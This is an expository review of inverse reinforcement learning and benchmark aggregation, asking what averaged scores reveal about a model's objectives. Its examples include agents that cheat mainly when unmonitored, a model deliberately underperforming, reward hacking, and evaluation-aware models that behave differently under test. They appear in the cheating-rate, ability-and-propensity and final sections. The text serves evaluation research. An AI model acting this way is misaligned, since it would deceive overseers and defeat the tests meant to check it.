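Many IRL methods summarise behaviour by its feature expectations, which Abbeel and Ng (2004) introduced in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each feature of the environment, such as driving in the middle lane or hitting another car, the summary gives the discounted total the agent can expect to accumulate. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal value, whatever the weights.

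Abbeel and Ng use this to imitate an expert whose weights they do not know. Their algorithm looks for weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, by as large a margin as possible. It then computes the best policy for those weights and repeats until the margin is small. A mixture of the policies found then performs almost as well as the expert under the true weights. But the algorithm may never find the true weights, because it only has to match the expert's feature expectations.

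Different behaviours can produce the same averages. Suppose a driver uses the motorway on half of all days and a toll bridge on half of all days. The driver may use both on the same days, or may always use exactly one of them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves this ambiguity by choosing the most random behaviour that has the observed averages. If all four combinations are possible, each then happens on a quarter of days, and the inferred weights for the motorway and the bridge are both zero, as if the driver were indifferent. A weighted sum of the two features can't express the preference of a driver who always uses both or neither.

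With suitable features, the method can still predict behaviour well. Ziebart and colleagues recorded the trips of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh and used fewer than 2,000 of these trips to learn weights for 22 features, such as types of road and turns. They then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their starts and destinations. On average, the predicted routes shared 79 per cent of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72 per cent when predicting the fastest route.

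An imitator can match a summary of behaviour closely and still behave differently in other ways. *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2023) trained an agent to play a turn-based combat game like 25 human players. For each level a person had played, the training data contained only seven totals, including shots, stabs and heals. A second network learned to distinguish the agent's totals from the players', and the agent received a reward for totals that this network classified as human.

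| training levels | players | agent |
|---|---|---|
| shots (used in training) | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| stabs (used in training) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| heals (used in training) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| health lost by the player's team (not used) | 31% | 55% |
| levels won (not used) | 89% | 66% |

On a level the agent had not seen in training, players won 91 per cent of games and the agent won 56 per cent. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues suggest adding more totals about defence. Adding them might well close this gap, but a developer can only add a total after noticing that something is missing.

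### Inferring individual rewards from a population

Often the summary covers a whole population. The usual model is a mean-field game, in which each of a very large number of agents responds to the overall distribution of the others. One way to infer rewards in such a game is to treat the population as a single agent that maximises the population's average reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, show that this is valid only if the agents cooperate fully.

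A town has two roads to the centre. The first always takes 60 minutes. The second takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it, and proportionally less if fewer people do. Drivers who care only about their own time all take the second road, since it is never slower. If half of them switched to the first road, the average journey would fall to 45 minutes. An observer who assumed that the drivers were minimising the group's average cost would have to conclude that they find an hour on the first road at least as bad as two hours on the second, when in fact they mind an hour on either road equally.

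Chen and colleagues instead look for a reward function under which no individual could do better by behaving differently. They tested this individual-level method and the population-level method on simulated populations of 100 agents. In three models where the agents did not cooperate, the individual-level method came close to the true behaviour, while the population-level method was further off. In two cooperative models both did well, though the individual-level method needed less data.

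The population-level method went wrong because of its behavioural model. In mean-field games, every agent follows the same policy, so the population's distribution is also the distribution of each individual's states. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) can therefore work from that distribution and the average features alone in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*. They recovered policies close to the true ones in simulations of spreading malware and consumer choice, but they note that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

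If people differ, averages don't describe individuals. A town where half of the commuters always drive and half always cycle has the same average share of drivers as one where every commuter tosses a coin each morning to choose between the two. A new cycle path might affect the two towns differently.

### A cheating rate from a single score

The same problem can arise when a safety researcher has only an average score. Suppose a developer tests an AI agent on many tasks where it could cheat, monitors half of them, and publishes only the overall cheating rate. The agent is Boltzmann-rational with c = 1. On unmonitored tasks, it values honest work more than cheating by an amount a. Monitoring increases this difference by d. The log-odds of cheating, meaning the logarithm of the probability of cheating divided by the probability of not cheating, are then −a on unmonitored tasks and −(a + d)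 on monitored ones. Here are two invented agents:

| | agent A | agent B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2.197 | 1.450 |
| d | 0 | 3.145 |
| cheating rate on unmonitored tasks | 10% | 19% |
| cheating rate on monitored tasks | 10% | 1% |
| published score | 10% | 10% |

Agents A and B have the same published score. A behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, while B mostly avoids cheating when it might be caught. If the developer stopped monitoring, A would still cheat on 10 per cent of tasks, but B would cheat on 19 per cent.

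Any two rates that add to 20 per cent fit this score. If we assume that monitoring never encourages cheating, the unmonitored rate must be between 10 and 20 per cent, so a lies between 1.39 and 2.20, but d could be zero or arbitrarily large. *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024) reports a similar difficulty with real data, and concludes that useful results about individuals are hard to get from aggregates without strong assumptions.

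Adding tasks makes the estimate of the 10 per cent rate more precise but doesn't distinguish the agents. If a coin toss decides whether each task is monitored, even the random variation in the score is identical for both. If exactly half of the tasks are monitored, B's results vary slightly less. With 1,000 tasks, the standard deviation is 9.0 cases of cheating for B and 9.5 for A. A researcher would need scores from roughly a thousand repetitions of the test to detect this difference reliably. Even then, they would learn only that one kind of task had a cheating rate of 19 per cent and the other 1 per cent, not which was which. *Count Bridges enable Modeling and Deconvolving Transcriptomic Data* (2026) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, the distribution of a sum determines the distributions of its parts, but not their order.

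A second test with a different share of monitored tasks would be much more useful. If the developer monitored 20 per cent of tasks, A would still score 10 per cent, but B would score 0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 1 = 15.4 per cent. The scores from the two tests give two equations for the two rates. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, prove that averages over varied groups can determine how individual outcomes depend on known features, if the outcomes are independent and equally noisy. They trained models on averages of four items and then predicted single items. For data on power plants, the mean squared error was 12.8, compared with 11.8 for a model trained on individual outcomes. For data on concrete, it was 31.8, compared with 24.8.

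This works only if the rates are the same in both tests. If the tasks in the second test were more tempting, agent A might cheat on 15.4 per cent of them whether or not they were monitored, and would then look exactly like B. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) states the general requirement that, among individuals with the same observed features, the average outcome must not depend on which group they belong to.

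The developer could avoid this assumption by publishing the two rates separately. With 500 tasks of each kind, A would cheat on average about 50 times on each, while B would cheat about 95 times on unmonitored tasks and 5 times on monitored ones, so even one test would distinguish them. The estimate of d for B would be less precise, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2.2 to 4.1, because it would depend on only about five cases of cheating on monitored tasks.

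These values of a and d also depend on the choice model. Suppose another agent never cheats when it knows it is being monitored, but fails to notice the monitoring on about 5 per cent of monitored tasks. If it cheats on 19 per cent of the tasks it believes are unmonitored, it will cheat on about 1 per cent of monitored tasks, as B does. A researcher who assumed that the agent always noticed the monitoring would estimate d at about 3.1, although no finite d describes this agent. If the developer made the monitoring easier to notice, this agent would stop cheating on monitored tasks, but B would not.

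## What averaged benchmark scores keep and lose

The cheating rate in the last example averaged over two kinds of task. A benchmark score usually averages over hundreds or thousands of test items, which can differ in many more ways, and it also depends on how the evaluator runs and grades the test. To infer a model's objectives from such a score, one first has to know how the score was produced.

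### How evaluators produce a score

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) breaks benchmark evaluation into three steps. The evaluator selects items, scores the model's result on each, and aggregates the scores into a single number. For ordinary accuracy, the evaluator uses every item in the benchmark, scores each answer 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, and takes the mean. All three steps are part of the summary function because each can change the number an observer receives.

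In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) also include the prompt and the settings for generating answers. They tested 10 language models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total, changing one step at a time where they could. The table shows some of the largest effects.

| model | first method | score | second method | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
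| Gemma-4 | find the answer in the model's text | 45.7% | compare the probabilities of the options | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | find the answer in the model's text | 85.9% | compare the probabilities of the options | 59.2% |
| Primus-Merged | require an exact match | 0.3% | accept a matching beginning | 80.0% |
| Gemma-4 (another benchmark) | leave out unreadable answers | 100.0% | count them as wrong | 0.2% |
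| GPT-5.4 | limit answers to 5 tokens | 0.3% | limit answers to 16 tokens | 81.4% |

The first two rows use the same multiple-choice questions. The evaluator can search the model's written response for the chosen option, or skip the response and check which option the model assigns the highest probability. Gemma-4 does much better with the second method and Qwen3.6 with the first. In the fourth row, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. In the last row, the company hosting GPT-5.4 did not accept limits below 16 tokens (short pieces of text), so every request failed. The 0.3 per cent score came from letters in the error messages that matched the correct options.

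These are extreme cases. Among the eight models whose scores differed between the two multiple-choice methods, the median difference was only 2.8 percentage points. But when Berriche and colleagues graded all the benchmarks consistently, nine of the 10 models moved by at least three ranks on at least one of them. An evaluator can correct an obvious mistake like the token limit, but choosing between the two multiple-choice methods is harder because neither is better in general.

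### Ability, propensity and grading error

To get a mark, a model has to be able to solve the item, it has to actually solve it, and the grader has to recognise the answer. If the grader never accepts a wrong answer, the score is the product of three shares: the items the model can solve, the share of those that it does solve, and the share of those that the grader marks as correct. The first share measures the model's ability. The second measures a propensity, which is how often a system does something it is able to do. Here are three invented models with the same score:

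| | model X | model Y | model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| items it can solve | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| of those, items it does solve | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| of those, items marked correct | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| score | 54% | 54% | 54% |

Model Z could solve far more items than the other two models, but it fails on 40 per cent of the items it could solve, perhaps because it is deliberately underperforming. Testing on more items would not separate the three shares, just as case counts could not separate contact rates from susceptibility.

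Reward inference needs the second share on its own, because failure on an item the agent could not have solved is no evidence about its objective. If a researcher treats each item as a Boltzmann-rational choice with c = 1 between succeeding and failing, and assumes that the model could always have succeeded, a score of 54 per cent implies that all three models value success only 0.16 more than failure. With the separate shares, the researcher would estimate a difference of 0.41 for Z and 2.20 for Y. No finite difference would fit X, which always succeeds when it can.

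### The mix of items

An average over several categories also depends on how many questions each category has. Suppose one model answers 80 per cent of science questions and 60 per cent of arts questions correctly, while another answers 70 per cent and 74 per cent. The second model leads by 72 to 70 if half of the questions are about science, but the first leads by 74 to 71 if 70 per cent of them are.

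Such reversals are common. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks with each question labelled by subject. In a test of 15 open-weight models on 32,954 English questions, 31 of the 105 model pairs (29.5 per cent) changed order between "Science" and "Art & Sports". Among pairs with total scores within five points of each other, the median difference in total score was 1.24 points, but accuracies in individual subjects typically differed by an average of 4.70 points.

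The mix of subjects also varies between benchmarks that evaluators use to summarise general ability. Humanities and social science make up about a quarter of the questions in Chatbot Arena and more than half of those in MMLU. With a separate score for each of BenchHub's six broad subjects, a reader could calculate the overall score for any mix.

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) look for uneven performance without using subject labels. They tested 36 models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and grouped the questions that a model responded to in similar ways. Their measure, Harmony, gives each group a weight that grows with its size and shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the overall average. Harmony is 1 if these weights are equal and falls towards 0 as the weight concentrates in one group.

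Removing questions that were too similar to others kept any one group from counting too heavily. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed fairly stable after the removal. Accuracy on PubMedQA, which tests biomedical knowledge, shifted substantially, and the change was statistically significant for many models. A PubMedQA score therefore depends a good deal on how many questions of each kind the benchmark includes.

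Groups can have very different accuracies and still produce a high Harmony, because the formula measures each group's distance from the average relative to the typical distance. Three equally large groups with accuracies of 50, 60 and 70 per cent have a Harmony of 0.98, and so do three with 30, 60 and 90 per cent. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that they did not design Harmony to measure the size of the differences. Finding out how much a model's performance varies still requires the accuracies themselves.

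### Skills behind a table of scores

Researchers can learn more by comparing many models on many benchmarks. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, collected the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks and looked for a small number of skills that could explain them. Their method, factor analysis, assumes that

P = ΘΛᵀ + noise.

P is the table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each task. Θ contains each model's level of each skill, and Λ contains the loadings, which show how strongly each task depends on each skill. The final analysis uses eight skills.

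The scores do not determine what these skills are. Suppose a model scores 3 on a coding test and 1 on a writing test, in units that allow comparison. We could say that it has a coding skill of 3 and a writing skill of 1. Or we could use a general skill g and a leaning towards coding t, with

coding score = (g + t)/√2 and writing score = (g − t)/√2.

The model then has g = 2.83 and t = 1.41, and both descriptions give the same scores. We can redescribe every other model in the same way, so adding models does not help us choose between the descriptions.

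In general, if Q is any rotation, then QQᵀ is the identity matrix and

(ΘQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ = ΘQQᵀΛᵀ = ΘΛᵀ.

Rotating the skills leaves the fit to the scores unchanged, much as the matrix M moved infections between age groups without changing their total. Maimon and colleagues require the skills to be uncorrelated and to vary equally between models, but rotation preserves both properties. With eight skills, there are 28 independent directions in which to rotate. An analyst can choose one solution with a rule such as Varimax, which favors rotations where each task depends mainly on a few skills. This makes the skills easier to interpret, but the other rotations fit the scores equally well. To rule them out, the analyst would need outside knowledge, for instance that a certain task does not depend on a certain skill.

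In the last step, two language models proposed names for the skills, such as "Social & ethical judgment", after seeing summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. Some results do not depend on the rotation, including how much of the variation in each task's scores the eight skills together explain. A researcher can therefore use the analysis to find redundant benchmarks without knowing what the true skills are.

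### From item-level results to one ability

Item-response models, which come from educational testing, use the separate result on every item. In the version that Hofmann and colleagues use, model i answers item j correctly with probability

1/(1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))).

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, and aⱼ is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If the discrimination is 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73 per cent chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 27 per cent chance for an item of difficulty 2.

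Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulties and discriminations from the results of 102 models. For each new model, they then chose the items most informative about its ability. With a fiftieth of the items, this gave steadier results on MMLU than a random sample of items did, and it better predicted the model's rank on a similar benchmark.

An ability estimate is still a summary. If several models answer the same items, the likelihood of θᵢ depends on model i's answers only through the sum of the discriminations of the items it got right. When all discriminations are equal, a model that solves only the chemistry questions gets the same ability estimate as one that solves only an equal number of history questions.

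In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to average scores. They used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. They therefore fix the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. A different choice of scale would change these numbers, but o1-mini would still be about halfway between the other two. Rewards inferred from an optimal agent in many environments also have an arbitrary scale and zero point.

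Ho and colleagues warn that with averages, a benchmark gets about twice the weight if someone splits it into two similar halves and enters them separately, even though no answers have changed. They accepted this because item-level results are not available for many benchmarks. They also acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and several did worse than predicted on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

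### Why a capability is not an objective

The item-response formula has the same form as a Boltzmann-rational choice between succeeding and failing, with c = aⱼ and a difference in value of θᵢ − bⱼ. It therefore fits a model that fails an item 73 per cent of the time because the item is hard and a model that could solve the item but deliberately fails at that rate equally well. Calling θᵢ an ability assumes that the model isn't failing deliberately.

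Factor analysis has further limitations for finding objectives. Maimon and colleagues adjust the scores on each task so that the average over all models is zero, which would remove any tendency that all 60 models shared to the same degree, however strong. A high level of "Social & ethical judgment" means that graders accept a model's answers to social and ethical questions, but the model might still act quite differently when it has a task to complete.

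### A test that separates guessing from knowledge

Evaluators can isolate a propensity more directly by recording what a model does when it fails. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test by the firm Artificial Analysis with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The instructions ask the model to answer only if it is confident and say that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. Another language model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is

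incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted),

so it shows how often the model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39 per cent, but their hallucination rates were 64 and 81 per cent. For every 100 questions, Grok 4 gave about 39 wrong answers and GPT-5 about 49, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show.

The current version has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not comparable with those from the original test. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page in early November 2026, while Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table also includes some figures derived from these definitions, marked "about".

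| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 68% | about 59% |
| wrong answers, as a share of all questions | about 22% | about 5% |
| hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| net score | 46 | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but on those it did not get right, it was about six times as likely to give a wrong answer. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. Newer models have since come out, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

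The hallucination rate is closer to a propensity than accuracy is, but it still depends partly on ability. Each model's rate covers only the questions it did not answer correctly, so models are compared on different questions. A model may also give a wrong answer because its confidence is too high, and recognising when an answer is likely to be wrong is an ability too.

Suppose a model gains 1 for a correct answer, loses w for a wrong one and gets 0 for not answering. To maximise its expected score, it should answer whenever its confidence is above w/(1 + w). That threshold is 50 per cent when w = 1, as in the net score. When w = 0, as in ordinary accuracy, the model should always answer. Now suppose a model often answers questions that it has only a 30 per cent chance of getting right. Its confidence may be accurate and its objective may put a low penalty on mistakes, with w below 0.43.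 Or its objective may penalise mistakes as much as the net score does, but its confidence may be too high, at 60 per cent. The hallucination rate is consistent with both explanations. A researcher could try to distinguish them by asking for the model's confidence or by changing the penalty in the instructions.

### When an average is enough

Averages have the advantage of being stable. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of answering each of 3,000 independent questions correctly, its score will typically be within about one percentage point of 60. Jackson and colleagues found that repeating the test ten times hardly changed the net scores of a sample of models. The choice of questions also made little difference. According to Artificial Analysis, the net scores of 86 models on published and unpublished questions had a correlation of 0.991 in October 2026.

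Averages also take little computation and can predict other results. Ho and colleagues could fit their whole statistical model in a few seconds. They compared its capability estimates with each AI model's time horizon, which measures how long people need for the tasks that the AI model can complete. The estimates explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while individual benchmarks explained a median of 62 per cent.

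A single number may keep nearly all the information that a large set of tests provides for ranking models roughly. Berriche and colleagues found that one dimension explained 95 per cent of the variation in 10 models' scores on 23 tasks. Even *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, which argues for more detail, calls aggregate scores "vital for high-level progress tracking". Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the firm's overall index is more useful for comparing language models than any other existing metric, but acknowledges that it may not suit every use.

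This supports using averages to identify which models are broadly stronger, but less so to compare models of similar strength. Despite the one dominant dimension, Berriche and colleagues found that two tests of the same skill, rating the severity of security flaws, ranked the 10 models quite differently. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order.

A stable average can also be a stable mix of ability and propensity. Artificial Analysis's overall index gives a weight of 10 per cent to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent to avoiding hallucinations, so a one-point rise in accuracy raises the index as much as a two-point fall in the hallucination rate. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points more than its predecessor on the index as it then stood. Only the separate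 figures show that its hallucination rate fell from 92 to 51 per cent while its accuracy rose by 4 points.

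## Reading a language model's objectives from its individual responses

Researchers try to infer a language model's objective from its individual responses, and none of the studies below relied on aggregate scores alone. Most of these studies examine models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers usually fit a reward model to people's judgements of responses, then train the language model to score well on it. Researchers who train the language model themselves know the reward it was trained on, so they can check their estimate of the objective against it.

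### Learning to prefer non-toxic text

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a reward from a toxicity classifier. To recover this reward, they paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the model before training. The base model turned each text into a list of numbers, and a weighted sum of these numbers gave the text's estimated reward. They then adjusted the weights until the non-toxic text in each pair scored higher by a set margin, penalizing pairs in the wrong order more heavily.

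The inferred rewards correctly classified 84 per cent of test sentences for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one, slightly better than the training reward itself. The test measured how well the rewards matched toxicity labels, not how closely they matched the training reward. A perfect copy of the training reward would have made the same mistakes and scored slightly lower. The choice of pairs also revealed much of what the method was supposed to infer. If every preferred text is non-toxic and every rejected text is toxic, the method can learn to detect toxicity even if training never changed the model.

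The result was also ambiguous. Fitting the smaller model's reward for 60 rounds produced 60 reward functions. Eight of the accurate ones classified sentences about equally well but gave them rewards of different sizes. Some mainly punished toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because developers can choose the version that suits their purpose. That is reasonable when training a new model, but an auditor needs to know which version, if any, describes the existing one.

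Retraining the smaller model with an inferred reward reduced the probability of toxic text from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, while the original reward reduced it to 6.7 per cent. A researcher could not tell from these averages alone whether the reward penalised insults, threats or something correlated with them, such as long answers.

### A better classifier can be further from the true reward

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, gave each model prompts likely to produce toxic text and paired one response from before training with one from after. They always treated the later response as preferred, without sorting the responses by toxicity. This gave 20,000 pairs for each model.

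Their method concentrates on "failures", the pairs of responses that the current reward estimate ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It fits extra weights to these pairs and either requires a larger gap between the two responses' scores or penalizes mistakes more heavily. Researchers can find failures using toxicity labels or, without labels, by looking for small or negative gaps. The table compares both versions with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The F1 score measures how well the inferred reward classifies responses, where 1 is perfect.

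| | F1 score | distance from training reward |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| failures found with labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| failures found from gaps | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The distance ignores scale and added constants. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 2, and two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would be about 1.4 apart. The version that classified best was further from the training reward than ordinary IRL was. (The paper's text has this the other way round, but its table does not support that.) The same happened with a max-margin version of the method, where the F1 score rose from 0.747 to 0.770 and the distance from 0.686 to 0.850. Classification depends only on which side of a threshold each response falls, so an estimate can classify well and still get the sizes of the rewards wrong. Using labels brought the estimate closer to the truth, but an auditor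 looking for an unknown objective would not have them.

Patel and colleagues prove that the extra constraints leave fewer reward functions that fit. Their conclusion that the distance from the true reward cannot increase does not follow, because the smaller set may exclude the true reward. Both responses in a pair are random samples, so the earlier one will sometimes be less toxic. In those pairs, requiring a large gap in favour of the later response pushes the estimate away from the training reward.

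The inferred rewards were still useful for training. One model produced toxic text about 6 per cent of the time after training with a failure-aware reward, compared with 9 per cent after training with a reward from ordinary IRL and 4 per cent with the true reward.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, also compare responses from before and after RLHF. For each prompt, they collect one response from the trained model and four from its predecessor. A separate network gives each response a score R and learns to pick out the one from the trained model. It assigns response i the probability

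exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ),

where the sum runs over all five responses. The method needs only sampled responses, but with enough of them the scores approach

R = log π_after − log π_before + a constant for each prompt,

where π_after and π_before are the probabilities that the two models give to the response. To interpret R as a reward, Beigi and colleagues assume that RLHF maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the earlier model. The strength of this penalty sets the scale of the reward, so if the strength is unknown, the scale is too.

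Suppose a model praises users' essays in 50 per cent of its responses before training and 80 per cent afterwards, and criticises them in the rest. The method then gives praise log(0.8/0.5) − log(0.2/0.5) = 1.39 more reward than criticism. Suppose another model praises essays in 80 per cent of its responses both before and after training. The two trained models behave identically, but the method gives praise and criticism equal rewards for the second one, because it recovers only what training changed.

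Because of the constant for each prompt, an observer can't compare rewards for responses to different prompts. This could matter for an agent that can influence what it will be asked next, though it doesn't matter for a model that only answers the questions it gets.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters and five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its table shows that this was the maximum.) The two rewards agreed on which of two responses was better in 84 to 88 per cent of cases. Beigi and colleagues then trained the earlier model again, using the inferred reward in place of the true one:

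| | before training | trained on inferred reward | trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| average true reward | 2.15 | 4.41 | 4.55 |
| how often a judge preferred it to the model trained on the true reward | 18% | 48% | 50% |
| KL divergence from the model trained on the true reward | 0.046 | 0.024 | 0 |

Training on the inferred reward recovered 94 per cent of the gain in average reward but removed only about half of the KL divergence, which measures how much the models' response probabilities differ. Beigi and colleagues call the two rewards functionally equivalent, but the response probabilities support this much less than the average reward does.

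They also use the network to find the causes of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training reward. They split the network's score into contributions from individual features and look for features that contribute unusually much to known examples of hacking. Further training that penalised these features reduced the share of harmless requests that one model refused from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, so the inferred reward can help repair a model. However, the features belong to the separate network, and the language model may produce its refusals in some other way. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacking, so researchers must already know what kind of fault to look for.

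### Honesty and kindness in the choice of words

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a psychological model of polite speech in which a speaker weighs three aims: giving information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. They had no known training reward to check their results against.

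In a typical question, someone has baked a cake and asks a speaker for an opinion. The speaker privately rates the cake from one to five stars, and the language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". In a separate task, the model answers whether each phrase fits each rating, which gives the phrases' literal meanings. Murthy and colleagues count how often the model chooses each phrase for each rating. They use Bayesian inference to estimate the weights of the three aims from these counts, assuming that the model's choices are Boltzmann-rational.

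These counts are a summary, but they keep the choices for each rating separate. If one-star and five-star cakes were equally common, counts pooled across ratings would not distinguish a model that calls one-star cakes terrible and five-star cakes amazing from one that does the opposite.

Murthy and colleagues tested the inferred weights on held-out data, where they had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn weights. Random weights are a weak baseline, however. They also instructed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, to be kind, or to be both. The inferred weights generally moved in the expected directions, and by more than in people given similar goals. This suggests that the method can detect a change in aims, but not that the sizes of the weights are right.

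The method can only find aims that its designers included. If a language model chose mild phrases because they were common in its training data, this might appear in the fit as kindness. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the three aims come from research on people and may not be the best description of a language model.

### From a good prediction to an objective

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) reports a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best estimate. A wide distribution means that many reward functions fit the behaviour. Even a narrow distribution depends on the behavioural model and on which reward functions the auditor considered, and it does not show that the language model has an objective of this kind.

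With the method of Beigi and colleagues, we can take the log ratio of almost any two models' response probabilities and call it a reward. If we added random noise to a model's parameters, we could infer a reward that perfectly explained the resulting change in behaviour, even though the noise wasn't chosen to achieve anything. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the model is pursuing a goal, just as a perfect fit to a case curve is no evidence for the chosen recovery rate when transmission can change freely every day. Beigi and colleagues say they want a reward that explains the change in behaviour and don't need to recover the exact training reward.

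Agreement with a known training reward is stronger evidence, because it shows that the method can recover much of what the developers rewarded, at least for similar prompts. But the model may have learned something else that earned the same reward. Suppose every insult in the training data contained a swear word, and one model learned to avoid insults while another learned to avoid swear words. Both would earn the full reward in training, and rewards inferred from their responses to similar prompts would agree with the training reward about equally well. But if a user asked for a cruel letter in polite language, the first model would refuse and the second would write it.

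To distinguish the two, a researcher has to find prompts for which the candidate objectives would lead to different responses, and then see how the language model responds. Joselowitz and colleagues tried something similar, but they tested the inferred reward functions rather than the language model. When they added toxic words to harmless sentences, the better reward functions gave lower rewards.

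### When behaviour depends on the test

Even well-chosen prompts may not reveal a model's objectives, because the model might recognise them as a test. In the earlier example of two agents with the same cheating rate, agent B cheated on 1 per cent of monitored tasks and 19 per cent of unmonitored ones. A researcher who saw only monitored tasks would infer that B valued honest work 4.6 more than cheating. On unmonitored tasks the difference is only 1.45.

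*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in general. An evaluation regime E is a testing procedure with a finite set H of possible interaction histories, which are sequences of inputs and responses. An alignment hypothesis θ specifies how the model behaves in all situations, including those outside the test. Its policy π_θ(a | h, z) gives the probability of response a after history h when the model has additional information z, such as the format of the prompt. A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on information that is statistically related to whether it is being tested, even if it does not understand that it is in a test.

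A hypothesis is verifiable under E if it is identifiable from what the evaluator could observe. The theorem makes three assumptions:

(i) The evaluator observes behaviour only in the finite set H.

(ii) The possible policies include some that depend on z.

(iii) There are two different hypotheses whose policies agree throughout the test but differ elsewhere.

No test within the regime can then distinguish these two hypotheses. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the model's responses, averaged over z. Since the two policies agree throughout the test, every history and every score computed from the histories has the same probability under both hypotheses. Passing the test therefore identifies only a set of policies that would all pass, and repeating the test does not shrink this set.

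Assumption (iii) already contains most of the conclusion. The proof does not use assumption (ii), which just makes (iii) plausible. The theorem would apply equally to a model that was never tested on a certain kind of question. Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse because the model may behave differently even when the user's question is the same. Suppose one model never cheats, while another cheats only when a certain phrase is missing from its instructions. If every test includes the phrase, neither model will cheat during testing, whatever the questions are.

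Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that must cross a grid containing deadly lava. In tests, the safe route always has guardrails, but in deployment only half of the layouts have them. The first agent always avoids the lava, while the second takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In deployment, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48 per cent. Santos-Grueiro also demonstrates with a real language model that behaviour can depend on signs of being tested. This shows that such models are possible, but not how common they are.

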